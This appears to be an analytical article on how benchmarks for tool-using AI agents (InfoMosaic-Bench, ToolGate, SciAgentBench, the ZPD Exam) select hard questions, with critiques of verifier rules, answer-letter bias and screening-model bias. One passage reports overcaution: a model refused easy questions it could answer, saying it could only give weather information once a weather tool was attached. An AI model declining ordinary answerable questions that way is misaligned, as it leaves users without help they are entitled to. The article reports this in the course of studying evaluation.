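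The stopping rule is also lenient. The loop ends when the verifier fails, and Du and colleagues mention no repeat test to confirm the failure. Suppose the verifier answers a question correctly with probability p in each round, and rewriting doesn't make the question harder. The chance of at least one failure in r rounds is then 1 − pʳ. For p = 0.7 and five rounds this is 83%, so a question that the verifier can usually answer will probably be kept. SealQA makes this much less likely by requiring repeated failures.

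### Scores with search and with domain tools

With web search as the only tool, GPT-5 scored 38.18%, the best of 14 models. OpenAI's o3 scored 36.35%, and Llama-4-Scout came last with 4.83%. Du and colleagues then tested GPT-5 and GLM-4.5 with the domain tools. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in each setting.

| Domain | Questions | Tools | GPT-5, search | GPT-5, domain tools | GLM-4.5, search | GLM-4.5, domain tools |
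|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maps | 135 | 20 | 32.59 | 40.00 | 24.44 | 30.37 |
| Video | 100 | 11 | 36.00 | 46.00 | 24.00 | 25.00 |
| Medicine and biology | 83 | 15 | 53.10 | 43.37 | 27.71 | 34.94 |
| Finance | 100 | 29 | 41.00 | 30.00 | 22.00 | 20.00 |
| Web | 100 | 2 | 29.00 | 32.00 | 11.00 | 7.00 |
| Multi-domain | 103 | 77 | 41.75 | 39.81 | 14.56 | 12.62 |
| All | 621 | 77 | 38.18 | 38.61 | 20.61 | 21.51 |

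Domain tools made almost no difference to overall scores. GPT-5 gained 0.43 points, or about three of the 621 questions, and GLM-4.5 gained 0.90 points, or about six. Changes within domains were larger. GPT-5 gained 7.41 points in maps and 10 in video, but lost 9.73 in medicine. Du and colleagues report its loss in finance as 9 points, but the scores they give, 41.00 and 30.00, differ by 11, so one of these figures must be wrong.

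### Is web search insufficient?

Du and colleagues conclude from GPT-5's score of 38.18% that web search alone is insufficient for questions like these. They present this as a main result on their project page, where they also explain that a model limited to web search had vetted the questions. Since a question was included only after a search had failed to answer it, low scores with web search partly reflect how the questions were selected. These scores can't show how often real questions in medicine or finance need more than a search.

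However, the filter did not reliably remove questions that search can answer. GPT-5 answered more than a third of the questions by search, even though the verifier, probably also GPT-5, had failed on each of them by search. A question passed the filter if one verifier failed on it once, perhaps with a single call. Human reviewers also revised some questions afterwards, which may have made a few of them easier.

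The score with domain tools is also a problem for the conclusion. If a score of 38.18% with search means that search is insufficient, then a score of 38.61% with domain tools means that domain tools are insufficient too, even though no filter had removed the questions those tools could answer. Du and colleagues say the bottleneck is how agents use tools, not which tools they have. That's plausible, but poor tool use could also explain much of the low score with search.

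Du and colleagues also checked the quality of 120 randomly chosen questions. Three graduate students rated each question before and after human correction for coherence, difficulty and how well the answer matched the conditions. The ratings were high even before correction, and the largest gain, 0.38 on a five-point scale, was in how well answers matched conditions. This is decent evidence that the questions are sound. It is only weak evidence that search can't answer them, because the students rated whether an agent would need several tools, and the study didn't measure whether a search would be enough.

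For the conference version, Du and colleagues also tested 36 people with engineering backgrounds on 60 questions. Three people tried each question, with 30 minutes to answer and access to any website or app that didn't use AI. They got 50 of 180 attempts right, or 27.8%, although the scores by domain add up to only about 45 correct attempts. On the same questions, GPT-5 with search scored 37.67%.

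People beat GPT-5 in only two domains, maps (43% to 33%) and video (37% to 28%). These are also the domains where domain tools helped GPT-5, and the people were free to use Google Maps and YouTube. Ten questions per domain is thin evidence, but it agrees with the tool results and has an obvious explanation, since walking times and the number of likes on a comment are rarely on pages that a search engine returns. All the map questions are in Chinese, so the search tool's coverage of Chinese pages, if poor, could also be part of the explanation. The conclusion that search is insufficient still seems fairly well supported for maps and video, but not for medicine and finance, where GPT-5 did better with search than with the domain tools.

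### What an unfiltered set would settle

The appendix comes close to a comparison with unfiltered questions. Du and colleagues report 45.1% accuracy on questions that skipped the refinement stage and 31.3% on questions that went through it. When the refiner made conditions vaguer without web search, accuracy was 41.7% in the table and 39.7% in the text.

InfoMosaic-Bench doesn't specify the model tested here, its tools or the number of questions. If the model had only web search, these figures support the paper's conclusion better than the headline score does. The model would have failed on 54.9% of the unrefined questions and 68.7% of the refined ones, so most of the failures would have happened without the filter, which would account for about 14 percentage points.

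Even then, the 14-point drop could have occurred because refinement removed shortcuts that only a search can exploit, or because it made the questions vaguer and therefore harder with any tool. To separate these explanations, Du and colleagues could run the same agent on the unrefined and refined questions, once with search only and once with search plus domain tools. The search-only score should fall much further than the score with both if refinement removes search shortcuts, while the two should fall by similar amounts if it only makes the questions vaguer.

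The gap between the two scores on the unrefined questions would also measure how much domain tools add when questions don't have to be unanswerable by web search alone. That estimate would still favour domain tools somewhat, because the synthesizer builds every question from their outputs.

### Tools that lower scores

In the single domains, Du and colleagues gave the agent that domain's tools instead of general web search, so there is no reason to expect an agent with domain tools to solve everything that an agent with search can. GPT-5's losses in medicine and finance therefore don't prove that extra tools can hurt.

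In finance, the list of tools suggests why web search does better. Most of the 29 tools return data such as quotes or income statements, often for a company the agent can already name. An agent can look up a company by name or stock symbol, but not by headquarters or revenue. One published question asks for a technology company in Austin, Texas, with second-quarter revenue between $70 million and $80 million. With only the finance tools, an agent more or less has to guess the company before it can check anything, whereas a web search can suggest candidates. The map and video tools do allow keyword searches, which is consistent with the gains in those domains.

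Medicine fits this explanation less well. Its tools can search for trials and articles, and GLM-4.5 gained 7.23 points with them while GPT-5 lost 9.73. Du and colleagues point to these tools' many parameters, which make incorrect calls more common. Another possibility is that much of the same information is on public websites such as ClinicalTrials.gov, where GPT-5 could find it by ordinary search.

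Some of these changes may also be due to chance. If we treat the two runs as independent samples, GPT-5's gains in maps and video and its losses in medicine and finance are each only about 1.3 to 1.6 standard errors. Comparing the runs question by question would be more sensitive, but Du and colleagues report only averages.

In two domains, the agent had other tools besides search. For the multi-domain questions it had all 77 tools, and both models scored 1.94 points lower, or two questions out of 103. For the web questions it also had a page reader, and GPT-5 gained 3 points while GLM-4.5 lost 4. These differences are too small to show that added tools do harm.

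Much stronger evidence comes from an experiment with very easy questions. Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Get in the Way*, asked six models 500 questions such as which planet is closest to the Sun. Each model answered once without tools and once with a related tool it didn't need, such as a lookup service for astronomical data. The models got 98.2% right without the tool and 63.5% with it.

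The drop varied widely between models. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4% and the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro from 99.8% to 65.6%, while GPT-OSS 20B lost about one point and Grok 4.1 Fast none. Bad tool results can't explain most of Flash-Lite's drop, because it called the tool in only 7.8% of cases. Instead, it often declined to answer. For example, it correctly named the anemometer without a tool, but when a weather tool was available it replied that it could only provide weather information. Adding one sentence of instructions recovered up to 45.6 points, so the models still had the knowledge and the drop is partly avoidable.

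These questions are far easier than a benchmark builder would want, and most of the models are from 2025. But a newer model can have a similar problem. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that Gemini 3's average score fell by 11.49% with tools on questions it could handle without them, and attributes the drop to the extra material that tool calls add to the model's context.

Tools can also hurt performance on harder questions in other ways. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes agents that used a wrong search result instead of their own correct knowledge, or that gave up after an empty search when they could have answered from memory. In *Beyond Static Tools* (2026), growing a library from 100 to 500 scientific tools sometimes lowered accuracy because near-duplicates made the right tool harder for the system to find.

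A model's failure with a tool attached therefore isn't evidence that a question is hard. If a builder had screened the 500 questions from Paturi and colleagues using Flash-Lite with the unnecessary tool, more than three-quarters would have passed as difficult. The verifier in InfoMosaic-Bench always had a search tool, so it may also have failed some questions that it could have answered from memory. The builders could identify these cases by testing each question closed-book, with search, with domain tools and with both. They could then record the settings in which the model answered correctly, instead of giving each question a single place in a hierarchy.

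## ToolGate: requiring failure without software and success with it

*ToolGate* (Zhang et al., September 2026) also tests questions with tools, which InfoMosaic-Bench does not do. A question qualifies only if several models fail it without software and an agent then solves it with the software.

The software is FEniCSx, a free package for solving partial differential equations, which describe phenomena such as heat flow or the stress in a beam. It uses the finite-element method, which divides a shape into a mesh of small pieces, like triangles, approximates the solution on each piece and solves the resulting equations together. The output is a precise number that is hard to work out by hand but can be reproduced with a short program.

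### The three gates

GPT-5.5 writes the candidate questions in Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, with access to FEniCSx. Its prompt contains a guide to FEniCSx, five example questions by experts and the outcomes of its most recent attempts. For each candidate, it returns a question, four options, a proposed answer and a script that computes that answer. It is instructed to base the wrong options on realistic mistakes in setting up the calculation.

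Each candidate then has to pass three gates:

1. **The script works.** The pipeline runs the script on a copy of the files that omits the proposed answer. The script has to finish and print a single answer that matches the proposal.
2. **Models fail without software.** A model sees only the question and the options, in three separate calls. If it picks the right option at least twice, the pipeline rejects the candidate. Zhang and colleagues can put several models at this gate, and a candidate has to defeat all of them.
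3. **An agent succeeds with software.** An agent gets the question in an empty workspace with FEniCSx and has 300 seconds to write its own solution. If it fails, the candidate goes to people for review.

ToolGate uses k = 3 and τ = 2/3 without tools, and k = 1 with them. The first gate tests only whether the generator's script and answer agree. If GPT-5.5 misinterpreted the question it wrote, both can be wrong in the same way.

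### One question through the gates

Item 0023 starts with a square divided into a grid of 17 by 14 rectangles, each cut into two triangles. A formula then shifts the grid points, which warps the square slightly. On the warped shape, the agent has to solve an equation like the one for steady heat flow in a material whose properties vary from place to place. The question fixes the value of the solution on the left and top edges and the flow across the right and bottom edges. The agent then adds up a weighted combination of the solution and its slope over the whole shape and reports the total to six decimal places. The options are (A) 0.058996, (B) 0.060723, (C) 0.060074 and (D) 0.061291.

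The generator's script returned B, the proposed answer. GPT-5.4, without software and with reasoning switched off, answered C in all three calls. The GPT-5.5 agent wrote its own FEniCSx program and got B, so the pipeline accepted the question.

The question spells out every step, and the difficulty is in the arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues concede that some of their questions need a computer because of the precision required, not because the ideas are hard. Despite the six decimal places, an estimate within half a per cent would be enough here, because the nearest wrong option is about 1% away from B. Even so, nobody could get that close in their head for a mesh with 270 grid points.

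The three answers of C look like good evidence that the question is hard. They turned out to be much weaker evidence than that.

### How a favourite letter passed for difficulty

In the first run, GPT-5.5 made 500 attempts, and 478 of them had scripts that reproduced the proposed answer. GPT-5.4 solved 260 of these without software, so the pipeline rejected them as easy. The agent solved 212 of the other 218.

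GPT-5.4 saw the options in the same order in all three calls. Zhang and colleagues found that it chose option C in 66% of calls. The generator had also put the correct answer at C disproportionately often, in 43.9% of the 478 candidates. GPT-5.4 was right in 86.0% of calls when the answer was C and in 29.4% when it wasn't.

A model that always answers C without reading the question would get about 210 of the 478 candidates right in every call and the other 268 wrong. The pipeline would label the first group easy and the second hard, although the labels would depend only on where the generator had put the answer. Repeating the call three times wouldn't help, because the model would answer C each time.

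GPT-5.4 was less extreme, but the published percentages imply that it chose C about half the time even when C was wrong. The number of rejections is also close to what those percentages would produce. If the three calls were independent, an accuracy of 86.0% would give at least two correct answers on about 95% of the questions with answer C, and an accuracy of 29.4% would do so on about 21% of the rest. That gives roughly 255 "easy" questions (199 plus 56), compared with 260 in the first run.

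GPT-5.4's preference for C could also make a question look hard when its answer was A, B or D. Item 0023 may be one of these questions.

Zhang and colleagues then repeated the test, shuffling the options separately for every call and grading the chosen value instead of the letter. GPT-5.4's accuracy now ranged from 28% to 33% depending on the position of the correct answer. Of the 260 candidates labeled "easy", 191 lost that label. GPT-5.4 solved 127 candidates in all, so 58 of them must be ones it had failed before. Changing only the order of the options therefore changed the labels of more than half the candidates (249 of 478).

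Other researchers have found each half of this problem separately. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, Tang, Duan and Cai (2026) had ten language models write multiple-choice questions. Llama models tended to put the correct answer at A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models at B, and Gemini models at B or C, while almost every model underused D. Prompting the models to spread the answers evenly helped, mostly with larger models and those trained to reason.

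*PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (Zhang, Qomi and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with ToolGate, is a set of 200 questions about a water-chemistry simulator. Without tools, GPT-5.4 chose B on 109 of the questions, although B was right on only 47. When it could run the simulator, it chose B only 56 times. The same model leaned towards C on another set of questions, so a benchmark builder can't just look up the letter a model chooses most often and correct for it.

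Letter preference is a particular problem when selecting hard questions. In *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, Ok, Park and Lee (2026) tested 41 open-weight models on 12 benchmarks. They asked each question several times, rotating the options so that each appeared once in every position, and counted how often a model's chosen option changed. Across model-benchmark pairs, this rate correlated with accuracy at −0.95. Each model's changes were concentrated on questions where it assigned its top two options similar probabilities. Position matters most on questions a model doesn't know the answer to, which are the ones a benchmark builder hopes to keep.

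Rotating the options would also be a slightly better remedy than shuffling them. With three random shuffles, the correct answer lands on C at least twice for about 16% of questions, and a model that always answers C would be counted as solving all of them. Ok and colleagues use four rotations for four options, so the same model would be right exactly once on every question and never reach a majority.

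Neither method removes a cue in the answer values. The correct answer is one of the two middle values in 80% of the 478 candidates, including item 0023. A model that picks one of those two at random is right 40% of the time instead of 25%. Zhang and colleagues say the generator has to fix this by varying where the correct value falls among the wrong ones.

### From 478 candidates to 128

Because of the letter problem, Zhang and colleagues restarted from all 478 candidates, this time with three models at the second gate.

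| Stage | Candidates | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script reproduces the answer | 500 | 22 | 478 |
| GPT-5.4 without tools, options shuffled | 478 | 127 | 351 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 without tools | 351 | 95 | 256 |
| GPT-5.5 without tools, medium reasoning | 256 | 121 | 135 |
| GPT-5.5 agent with FEniCSx | 135 | 5 | 130 |
| Exact duplicates | 130 | 2 | 128 |

Only 68 of the first run's 212 questions are among the 130. The agent solved the other 62 of the 130 later, and the first run had rejected at least 56 of those as too easy. So because of the letter preference, the first run had accepted many questions that models could answer without software and rejected many that these models couldn't.

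Almost all of the selection happens at the second gate, which removes 343 candidates, while the third gate removes five. Some of the 343 were probably removed because models guessed correctly. A model that guesses gets at least two of three calls right on about 16% of four-option questions, so three guessing models in a row would remove about 40% of any set. GPT-5.4 and Opus each removed about 27% of the candidates they saw, which isn't hugely more than 16%, so many of those questions may well have needed the software. This kind of error discards good questions without adding bad ones, so it does little harm when a generator can produce more.

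GPT-5.5, by contrast, solved 47% of the candidates it was given, so stopping after the first two models would have left 121 questions in the benchmark that a stronger model can answer without FEniCSx.

The order of the tests saves money because GPT-5.5, the most expensive model tested without tools, is run on only 256 candidates. As a result, its score without tools on all 478 is unknown, and readers need that figure to judge how much of the final gap comes from the filter. The score could be at most 72% (343 of 478), which assumes that GPT-5.5 would also have solved all 222 candidates that GPT-5.4 or Opus solved. The agent solved 97% of the candidates it tried in the first run, so the gap before any filtering was probably at least 25 points, and FEniCSx questions do seem to be hard without a computer. In the final set, the rules of admission guarantee that the models at the second gate score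 0% under the two-of-three rule and that the agent scores 100%.

### Disagreement without tools, agreement with them

Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 and Opus on all 478 candidates without tools and with shuffled options. The two models disagreed on 167 candidates (34.9%). Only Opus solved 95 of those, and only GPT-5.4 solved the other 72.

The two models agreed on the other 65% of candidates, or 311, but much of that agreement is what chance would produce. GPT-5.4 failed 73% of the candidates and Opus failed 69%, so they would agree on about 281 even if their results were independent, mostly because both would fail. Knowing that GPT-5.4 failed a question therefore helps only a little in predicting whether Opus will fail it too.

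Differences between the models explain only part of this disagreement. Both models were often guessing, so a second run of GPT-5.4 with new shuffles would also disagree with its first. Zhang and colleagues could measure this by repeating the same screen and counting how many labels change. Either way, a builder has only weak evidence that other models will fail when one model fails in three calls.

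Zhang and colleagues gave Opus the software and the 212 questions that the GPT-5.5 agent had solved in the first run. Opus solved 209 and timed out on the other three.

GPT-5.5 had already solved all 212 of these questions. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the test could therefore reveal questions that GPT-5.5 solves and Opus doesn't, but not the reverse. This selection can't have made much difference, since the GPT-5.5 agent had failed only six of the 218 candidates it tried. If Opus had failed all six, it would still have solved 96% of the 218.

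More importantly, both agents score close to the maximum. Two agents that each solve 97% of a set have to agree on at least 94% of it, however different they are. The result therefore doesn't show that screening with tools generally depends less on the choice of model. On questions that agents solve only half the time, they might disagree as much as the models did without tools.

As a result, the final set can't rank the agents that defined it, and it probably can't rank other agents that do as well as Opus. It may still be useful for testing whether a weaker agent can operate FEniCSx at all.

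### Software, code or extra steps?

A model gives one reply at the second gate, while the agent at the third takes many steps in a workspace where it can run code, read error messages and try again. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn that the gap between the two gates isn't due to tool access alone.

The second gate withholds code execution along with FEniCSx, so passing it shows that a model needs to run code, but not that it needs specialist software. Item 0023, for example, has a small mesh and a standard equation, and an agent with ordinary Python could probably write its own finite-element solver for it. Zhang and colleagues could test whether FEniCSx itself matters by running the same agent in the same workspace with Python but without FEniCSx.

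It is also unclear how much the agent gains from extra time and steps. One comparison covers 115 questions that GPT-5.4 and Opus both failed without tools. GPT-5.5 without tools solved 16 of these with reasoning off and 47 at medium reasoning, which shows that more thinking helps a lot even without software. The agent solved all 115, but this result was guaranteed because they all come from the 212 questions it had solved in the first run.

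On the water-chemistry questions, requiring five models to reason step by step before answering changed their scores by between −4 and +8 points. With the simulator, the same models scored 15 to 41.5 points above the better of their two no-tool scores, so longer reasoning can't explain most of that gain. But the agents using the simulator also had a workspace and up to 24 steps, so the comparison doesn't isolate the simulator's effect.

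*PHREEQC-MCQ-200* also tests agents with tools on the questions they had already answered correctly without them, a step ToolGate skips. GPT-5.4 got 54 questions right without the simulator, then missed 19 of them with it. Guessing is a simpler explanation for most of these misses than the paper's, which is that tools have a hidden downside. GPT-5.4 scored 27% without tools, barely above the 25% expected by chance, so many of its 54 correct answers were probably lucky. With the simulator, it solved 65% of those 54 questions and 72.5% of the whole set. For the other four models, the two percentages are within about five points of each other. A correct answer without tools therefore barely predicted whether the agent would solve the question with them. ToolGate's second gate treats such answers as a sign that a question is easy, and its two-of-three rule only partly protects against lucky ones.

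Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026), working in a different field, used a better design for separating the effect of tools from that of everything around them. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* studied two agents, DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, that write code to crop, edit or measure images while answering questions about them. The researchers ran each agent normally and again with an instruction not to use tools, and also trained a separate model that had never seen a tool call. Of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, 93.2% were also solved in at least one of the two tool-free settings. For Thyme, the figure was 96.0%. Counting success in either setting favors the tool-free side, but it means that few of the agents' successes depended on the tools.

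Guo and colleagues then kept an agent's tool calls but blanked out the results in one test, and deleted the calls but kept the results in another. DeepEyesV2's pattern of right and wrong answers stayed closer to normal in the first test. Writing the code seems to have affected its answers more than the code's output did.

Zhang and colleagues could do the same by letting their agent write FEniCSx programs without returning any output. Withholding the output would almost certainly have a much larger effect than it did for the image agents, since nobody can get the answer to item 0023 from a program that hasn't run. But the test would show how many of the 128 questions become solvable just because the agent has more time and a place to write.

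### Two types of question

The generator could write about anything FEniCSx can do. Its five example questions all concerned one kind of equation on a square with a hole in it, and it moved away from them. But 147 of the 212 questions accepted in the first run are about interpolation with Basix, the FEniCSx component that defines the building blocks of a mesh calculation. Another 63 are about warped meshes, like item 0023, and only two are about anything else.

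Many of the questions are also close copies of each other. Zhang and colleagues measured the similarity of two questions as the share of all their words that appear in both. With a threshold of 0.7, the largest group of similar questions contains about 140 of the 212 questions (66%). Keeping only one question from that group would leave at most 73.

The feedback to the generator is a likely cause. Before each round, GPT-5.5 receives its 20 most recent results and a summary of scripts that repeatedly failed. This probably steers it toward candidates like those that just passed, and nothing in the loop rewards trying a new topic. Zhang and colleagues don't report how varied the 478 candidates were, so it's hard to tell how much of the narrowing comes from the generator and how much from the gates.

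A narrow set of questions makes scores look more certain than they are. An agent will probably get most of the Basix interpolation questions right or most of them wrong, depending on whether it understands how to do the interpolation. A score on 128 such questions is closer to a measurement of two skills than to an average over 128 separate tests.

Removing exact duplicates took out only two questions, because a question counts as new if even one coefficient differs. DRBENCHER has a stricter rule. Lee and colleagues convert each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and link any two questions that are too similar. They remove the question with the most links and repeat until no links are left. They also allow at most three questions about any one entity, each from a different template. Before human review, their 354 questions came from 129 templates.

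A filter like this can remove excess questions on an overrepresented topic, but it can't add questions on a missing one. Covering missing topics requires telling the generator what to write about. Zhang and colleagues suggest setting a quota for each topic and penalizing candidates that resemble earlier ones.

### A defect in most of the surviving questions

Zhang and colleagues report the most serious problem only among the limitations at the end of the paper. After filtering, they found a recurring mistake in how the questions handle the layout of FEniCSx data. It affects 97 of the 130 questions that passed all three gates, and possibly five more that they couldn't settle. The remaining 28 don't have this mistake but may still be wrong for other reasons.

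They don't specify which layout rule is involved, but the software's documentation describes one that is easy to break. According to FEniCS Project's *basix.interpolation*, a program that interpolates a function has to list the function's values first by component and then by point. For a flow with a horizontal part x and a vertical part y, measured at three points, the correct order is x1, x2, x3, y1, y2, y3. A program that goes point by point, as x1, y1, x2, y2, x3, y3, supplies the same six numbers and runs without an error message, but it returns a wrong result.

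The first gate can't catch this, because the script and the proposed answer contain the same mistake. The third gate might catch it, since the agent writes its own program. But the agent and the generator both run on GPT-5.5, so the agent may misread the documentation in the same way.

Using a different model doesn't seem to help much. At least 35 of the 97 affected questions must be among the 212 that Opus also tried, and Opus failed only three of those, so it chose the reference answer on at least 32 questions with the defect. Perhaps Opus made the same mistake, or the wording of the questions led both agents to it. It's also possible that some agents calculated a different value and picked the closest option.

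Requiring success with tools therefore offers limited protection against faulty questions when the same kind of model writes the question, the script and the solution. An agent that gets the right result may be marked wrong, as with DRBENCHER's outdated database entries.

Generating the 500 candidates took 29.4 hours of agent time, or about 14 minutes for each of the 128 final questions. If only the 28 questions without the defect are usable, it took about an hour for each. Zhang and colleagues think an extra automatic check could catch this defect in future, which seems likely now that the defect is known. Other defects would need their own checks, which could be written only after someone noticed the problem.

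### SciAgentBench: a looser version of the same idea

SciAgentBench, released in February 2026, also requires failure without tools and success with them, but each condition is weaker. In *SciAgentGym*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2026) started with about 5,000 tasks from existing science benchmarks, including GPQA. They had four models try each task without tools and dropped the tasks on which average accuracy was above 50%. They then ran the remaining tasks in an environment with 1,780 scientific tools and kept those that produced a complete and valid sequence of tool calls, which they call a golden trace. After experts confirmed that the tasks need several steps of reasoning, 259 tasks were left, with 1,134 sub-questions.

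ToolGate rejects a question if any of its three models solves it without tools. SciAgentBench can keep a task even if one of its four models solves it every time. Its main text drops tasks on which more than 50% of attempts succeed, but its appendix keeps only tasks below 50%, so it is unclear whether a task at exactly 50% stays.

A golden trace shows that the tools can produce the answer, but the task may not need them. One published task asks which visible colours a thin film reflects most strongly, given a thickness of 350 nanometres and a refractive index of 1.4. The expert's solution multiplies 2 × 1.4 × 350 to get 980, then divides by 1.5 and 2.5 to get wavelengths of 653 and 392 nanometres. Three tool calls confirm the result and plot it, but anyone who remembers the formula can do the calculation with a pocket calculator.

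GPT-5 solved 32.3% of the tasks without tools and 41.3% with them, the best score in both settings. The averages across all 19 models were 23.3% and 28.3%. ToolGate's rules guarantee its jump from 0% to 100%, so comparing that jump with these modest gains doesn't show that FEniCSx is the more useful tool. Shen and colleagues compare a single reply with an agent that can take up to 50 rounds, so their gains, like ToolGate's, combine the effects of tools and extra steps.

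SciAgentBench's looser rules have advantages. They don't determine the score with tools in advance, and the best agent still fails most of the tasks, so the benchmark can separate strong agents, which ToolGate's questions probably can't. Its tasks are also much more varied. Shen and colleagues kept the original mix of subjects when they sampled tasks, which gave 109 in physics, 81 in chemistry, 37 in materials science and 32 in the life sciences.

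Two of the models that filtered the tasks, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also appear in the results, which could make their gains from tools look too large. There is little sign of this, since Grok 4.1, which had no part in the filter, gained 9.9 points, compared with 9.0 for GPT-5 and 7.8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Averaging over four models also keeps any single model's failures from deciding which tasks stay.

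The choice of filter models may have had a bigger effect on the kind of task that survived. About 65% of the tasks include images, but DeepSeek-R1, one of the four models, accepts only text. If it failed every task that depends on an image, the other three would have needed to average above two-thirds to remove such a task, compared with 50% or less for a text task that DeepSeek-R1 could solve half the time. Some image tasks may therefore have counted as hard because DeepSeek-R1 couldn't process the images.

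## The ZPD Exam: one model sets both limits

ToolGate and SciAgentBench filter questions with several models, while the ZPD Exam, Alibaba's benchmark for research agents, uses one. That model must fail each question without tools and solve it with them. In *AgentFrontier*, Chen, Qiao and colleagues (2025) borrow the idea from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, whose zone of proximal development (ZPD) covers the tasks that a learner can't yet do alone but can do with help.

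### From papers to questions

A pipeline called the AgentFrontier Engine writes both the exam and a set of training questions. For the exam, it starts from 30,000 scientific papers published between 2023 and 2025. It condenses them into short passages, groups related passages in threes, and has a model write a question and a short answer from each group. An agent with tools then makes the question harder over several rounds by adding background, a more abstract principle or a calculation. In one published example, a question about which test confirms weak hip muscles ends up as one about what percentage of the nerve signal a patient must have lost for the pelvis to tilt by 20 degrees.

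A question enters the exam only if a baseline model fails it in all three attempts without tools and solves it in all three with them. Backtrader-Bench uses the same rule with fewer attempts. The first version has a private set and 1,024 public questions, 37% of them in mathematics and 24% in computer science. All questions have open answers, so a model's bias towards one answer letter can't affect the result as it did in ToolGate.

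*Expanding the Capability Frontier of LLM Agents with ZPD-Guided Data Synthesis* (Chen, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the paper, identifies the baseline model as DeepSeek-R1-0528, a reasoning model from May 2025. The original version doesn't name it. The same model writes the first draft of every question, and DeepSeek-R1 also runs the agent that makes the questions harder. The paper describes one set of tools, which the baseline presumably had too: Google Search, Google Scholar, a page reader and a Python sandbox.

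For the training questions, Chen and colleagues set the limits with two models. R1 has to fail without tools, and the newer DeepSeek-V3.1 has to succeed with them at least once in three attempts. In a trial, this accepted 33.1% of the candidates, compared with 24.0% when R1 set both limits. Using one model accepts fewer questions, but it's the better design for an exam about tools, because a stronger second model might succeed for reasons unrelated to them.

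### The baseline and its relatives

The baseline scores 0% without tools and 100% with them on its recorded attempts, as the rule requires. Chen and colleagues don't report a new run of the baseline, so it has no ordinary score. The table gives the percentages they report for other models.

| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4.9 | 47.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.8 | 51.3 |
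| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.3 | 58.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.6 | 63.8 |
| GPT-5 | 11.3 | 75.0 |
| o3 | 9.9 | 77.6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 6.0 | 86.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8.2 | 93.1 |
| AgentFrontier-30B-A3B | not reported | 93.4 |

Chen and colleagues divide the scores into three zones. The lowest, below 20, contains models that rely on knowledge from training, such as GPT-5 without tools. The middle zone, from 20 to 60, contains agents held back by a "reasoning bottleneck". The highest, above 60, contains agents that have mastered tool use, such as DeepSeek-V3.1.

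The baseline's model family is among the leaders. DeepSeek developed V3.1 from the same V3 base model as R1, and V3.1 has the best score of any model that Chen and colleagues didn't train. The only model that scored higher, AgentFrontier-30B-A3B, is a version of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B trained on V3.1's solutions to use tools.

V3.1 may simply be good at this kind of research, but BrowseComp results give some reason for doubt. V3.1 scores 30.0% on that benchmark according to DeepSeek's model card, about 25 points below the 54.9% that *SearchArt* lists for GPT-5. On the ZPD Exam, V3.1 is 18 points ahead of GPT-5. However, the two benchmarks test different skills with different setups. Claude 4 Sonnet, which is unrelated to DeepSeek, also beats GPT-5 on the exam, so perhaps the tools or instructions suited GPT-5 badly.

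GPT-5 misses a quarter of the questions, which is still odd because R1 solved every one of them three times in a row, although DeepSeek reports only 8.9% for R1 on BrowseComp. R1 drafted the reference answers, so its three successes partly measure whether it agrees with itself. Some of these answers may be ones that DeepSeek models tend to give, rather than the only correct ones.

Evidence from other tasks suggests that models do better on tests they wrote. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts in languages such as Bemba and Aymara, translate them into English and rank the translations. Each model ranked itself first on average. The advantage from writing the test fell from 0.26–0.55 of a rank place to 0.09–0.24 when an independent program did the grading. *Silencer* (2025) also finds self-bias in models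 that generate benchmarks and traces it to several causes. The ZPD Exam avoids bias from self-grading because OpenAI's o3-mini marks the answers. The bias from writing the test may also be weaker in English, since Xu and colleagues link it to the repetitive text that models produce in languages they know poorly.

Requiring success with tools seems to remove some faulty questions. Chen and colleagues had graduate students check 200 training candidates that V3.1 failed three times, and the students found defects in 10.5% of them. Of 200 candidates that V3.1 solved, more than 96.5% passed a check of both the question and the solution. If those figures are right, the rule discards about nine sound questions for each faulty one.

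The share of faulty questions may be higher, though. Chen and colleagues blame the agent for one wrong answer that could just as well be due to an ambiguous question. The agent found a distance of 3.6–3.8 ångströms in the right paper and answered 3.6, but the reference answer was above 5.5, which applied to a different biological context in the same paper. Both checks covered training questions, and Chen and colleagues report no such check for the exam.

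### The arithmetic of selecting on success

Suppose two equally able models, A and B, each solve 60% of a large pool of questions with tools, and their successes are independent. A benchmark builder keeps only the questions that A solved. A scores 100% on its recorded answers, while B still scores 60%, because A's success on a question doesn't make B's any more likely. The 40-point gap comes entirely from choosing A as the screening model.

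A new attempt by A removes the part of its score that was luck. If two attempts each succeed with probability p, and their outcomes have correlation ρ, then

P(second succeeds | first succeeded) = p + ρ(1 − p).

With p = 60%, A's new score is 60% if its successes were pure luck (ρ = 0) and 100% if it always solves the same questions (ρ = 1). Real models are somewhere in between. Suppose A solves each question in half the pool 90% of the time and each question in the other half 30% of the time, which averages 60%. Then ρ is 0.375, A's new score is 75%, and the gap to B shrinks from 40 points to 15.

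Requiring three successes, as the ZPD Exam does, makes the filter more reliable but also gives A, the screening model, a more lasting lead. A question that A solved three times is much more likely to come from its strong half, so A's new score is 88% and its lead is 28 points.

Now add a third model, C, which also solves 60% of the pool but is strong on the same half as A.

| Score on the kept questions | A solved them once | A solved them three times |
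|---|---|---|
| A, recorded answers | 100% | 100% |
| A, new attempt | 75% | 88% |
| C, same strengths as A | 75% | 88% |
| B, unrelated strengths | 60% | 60% |

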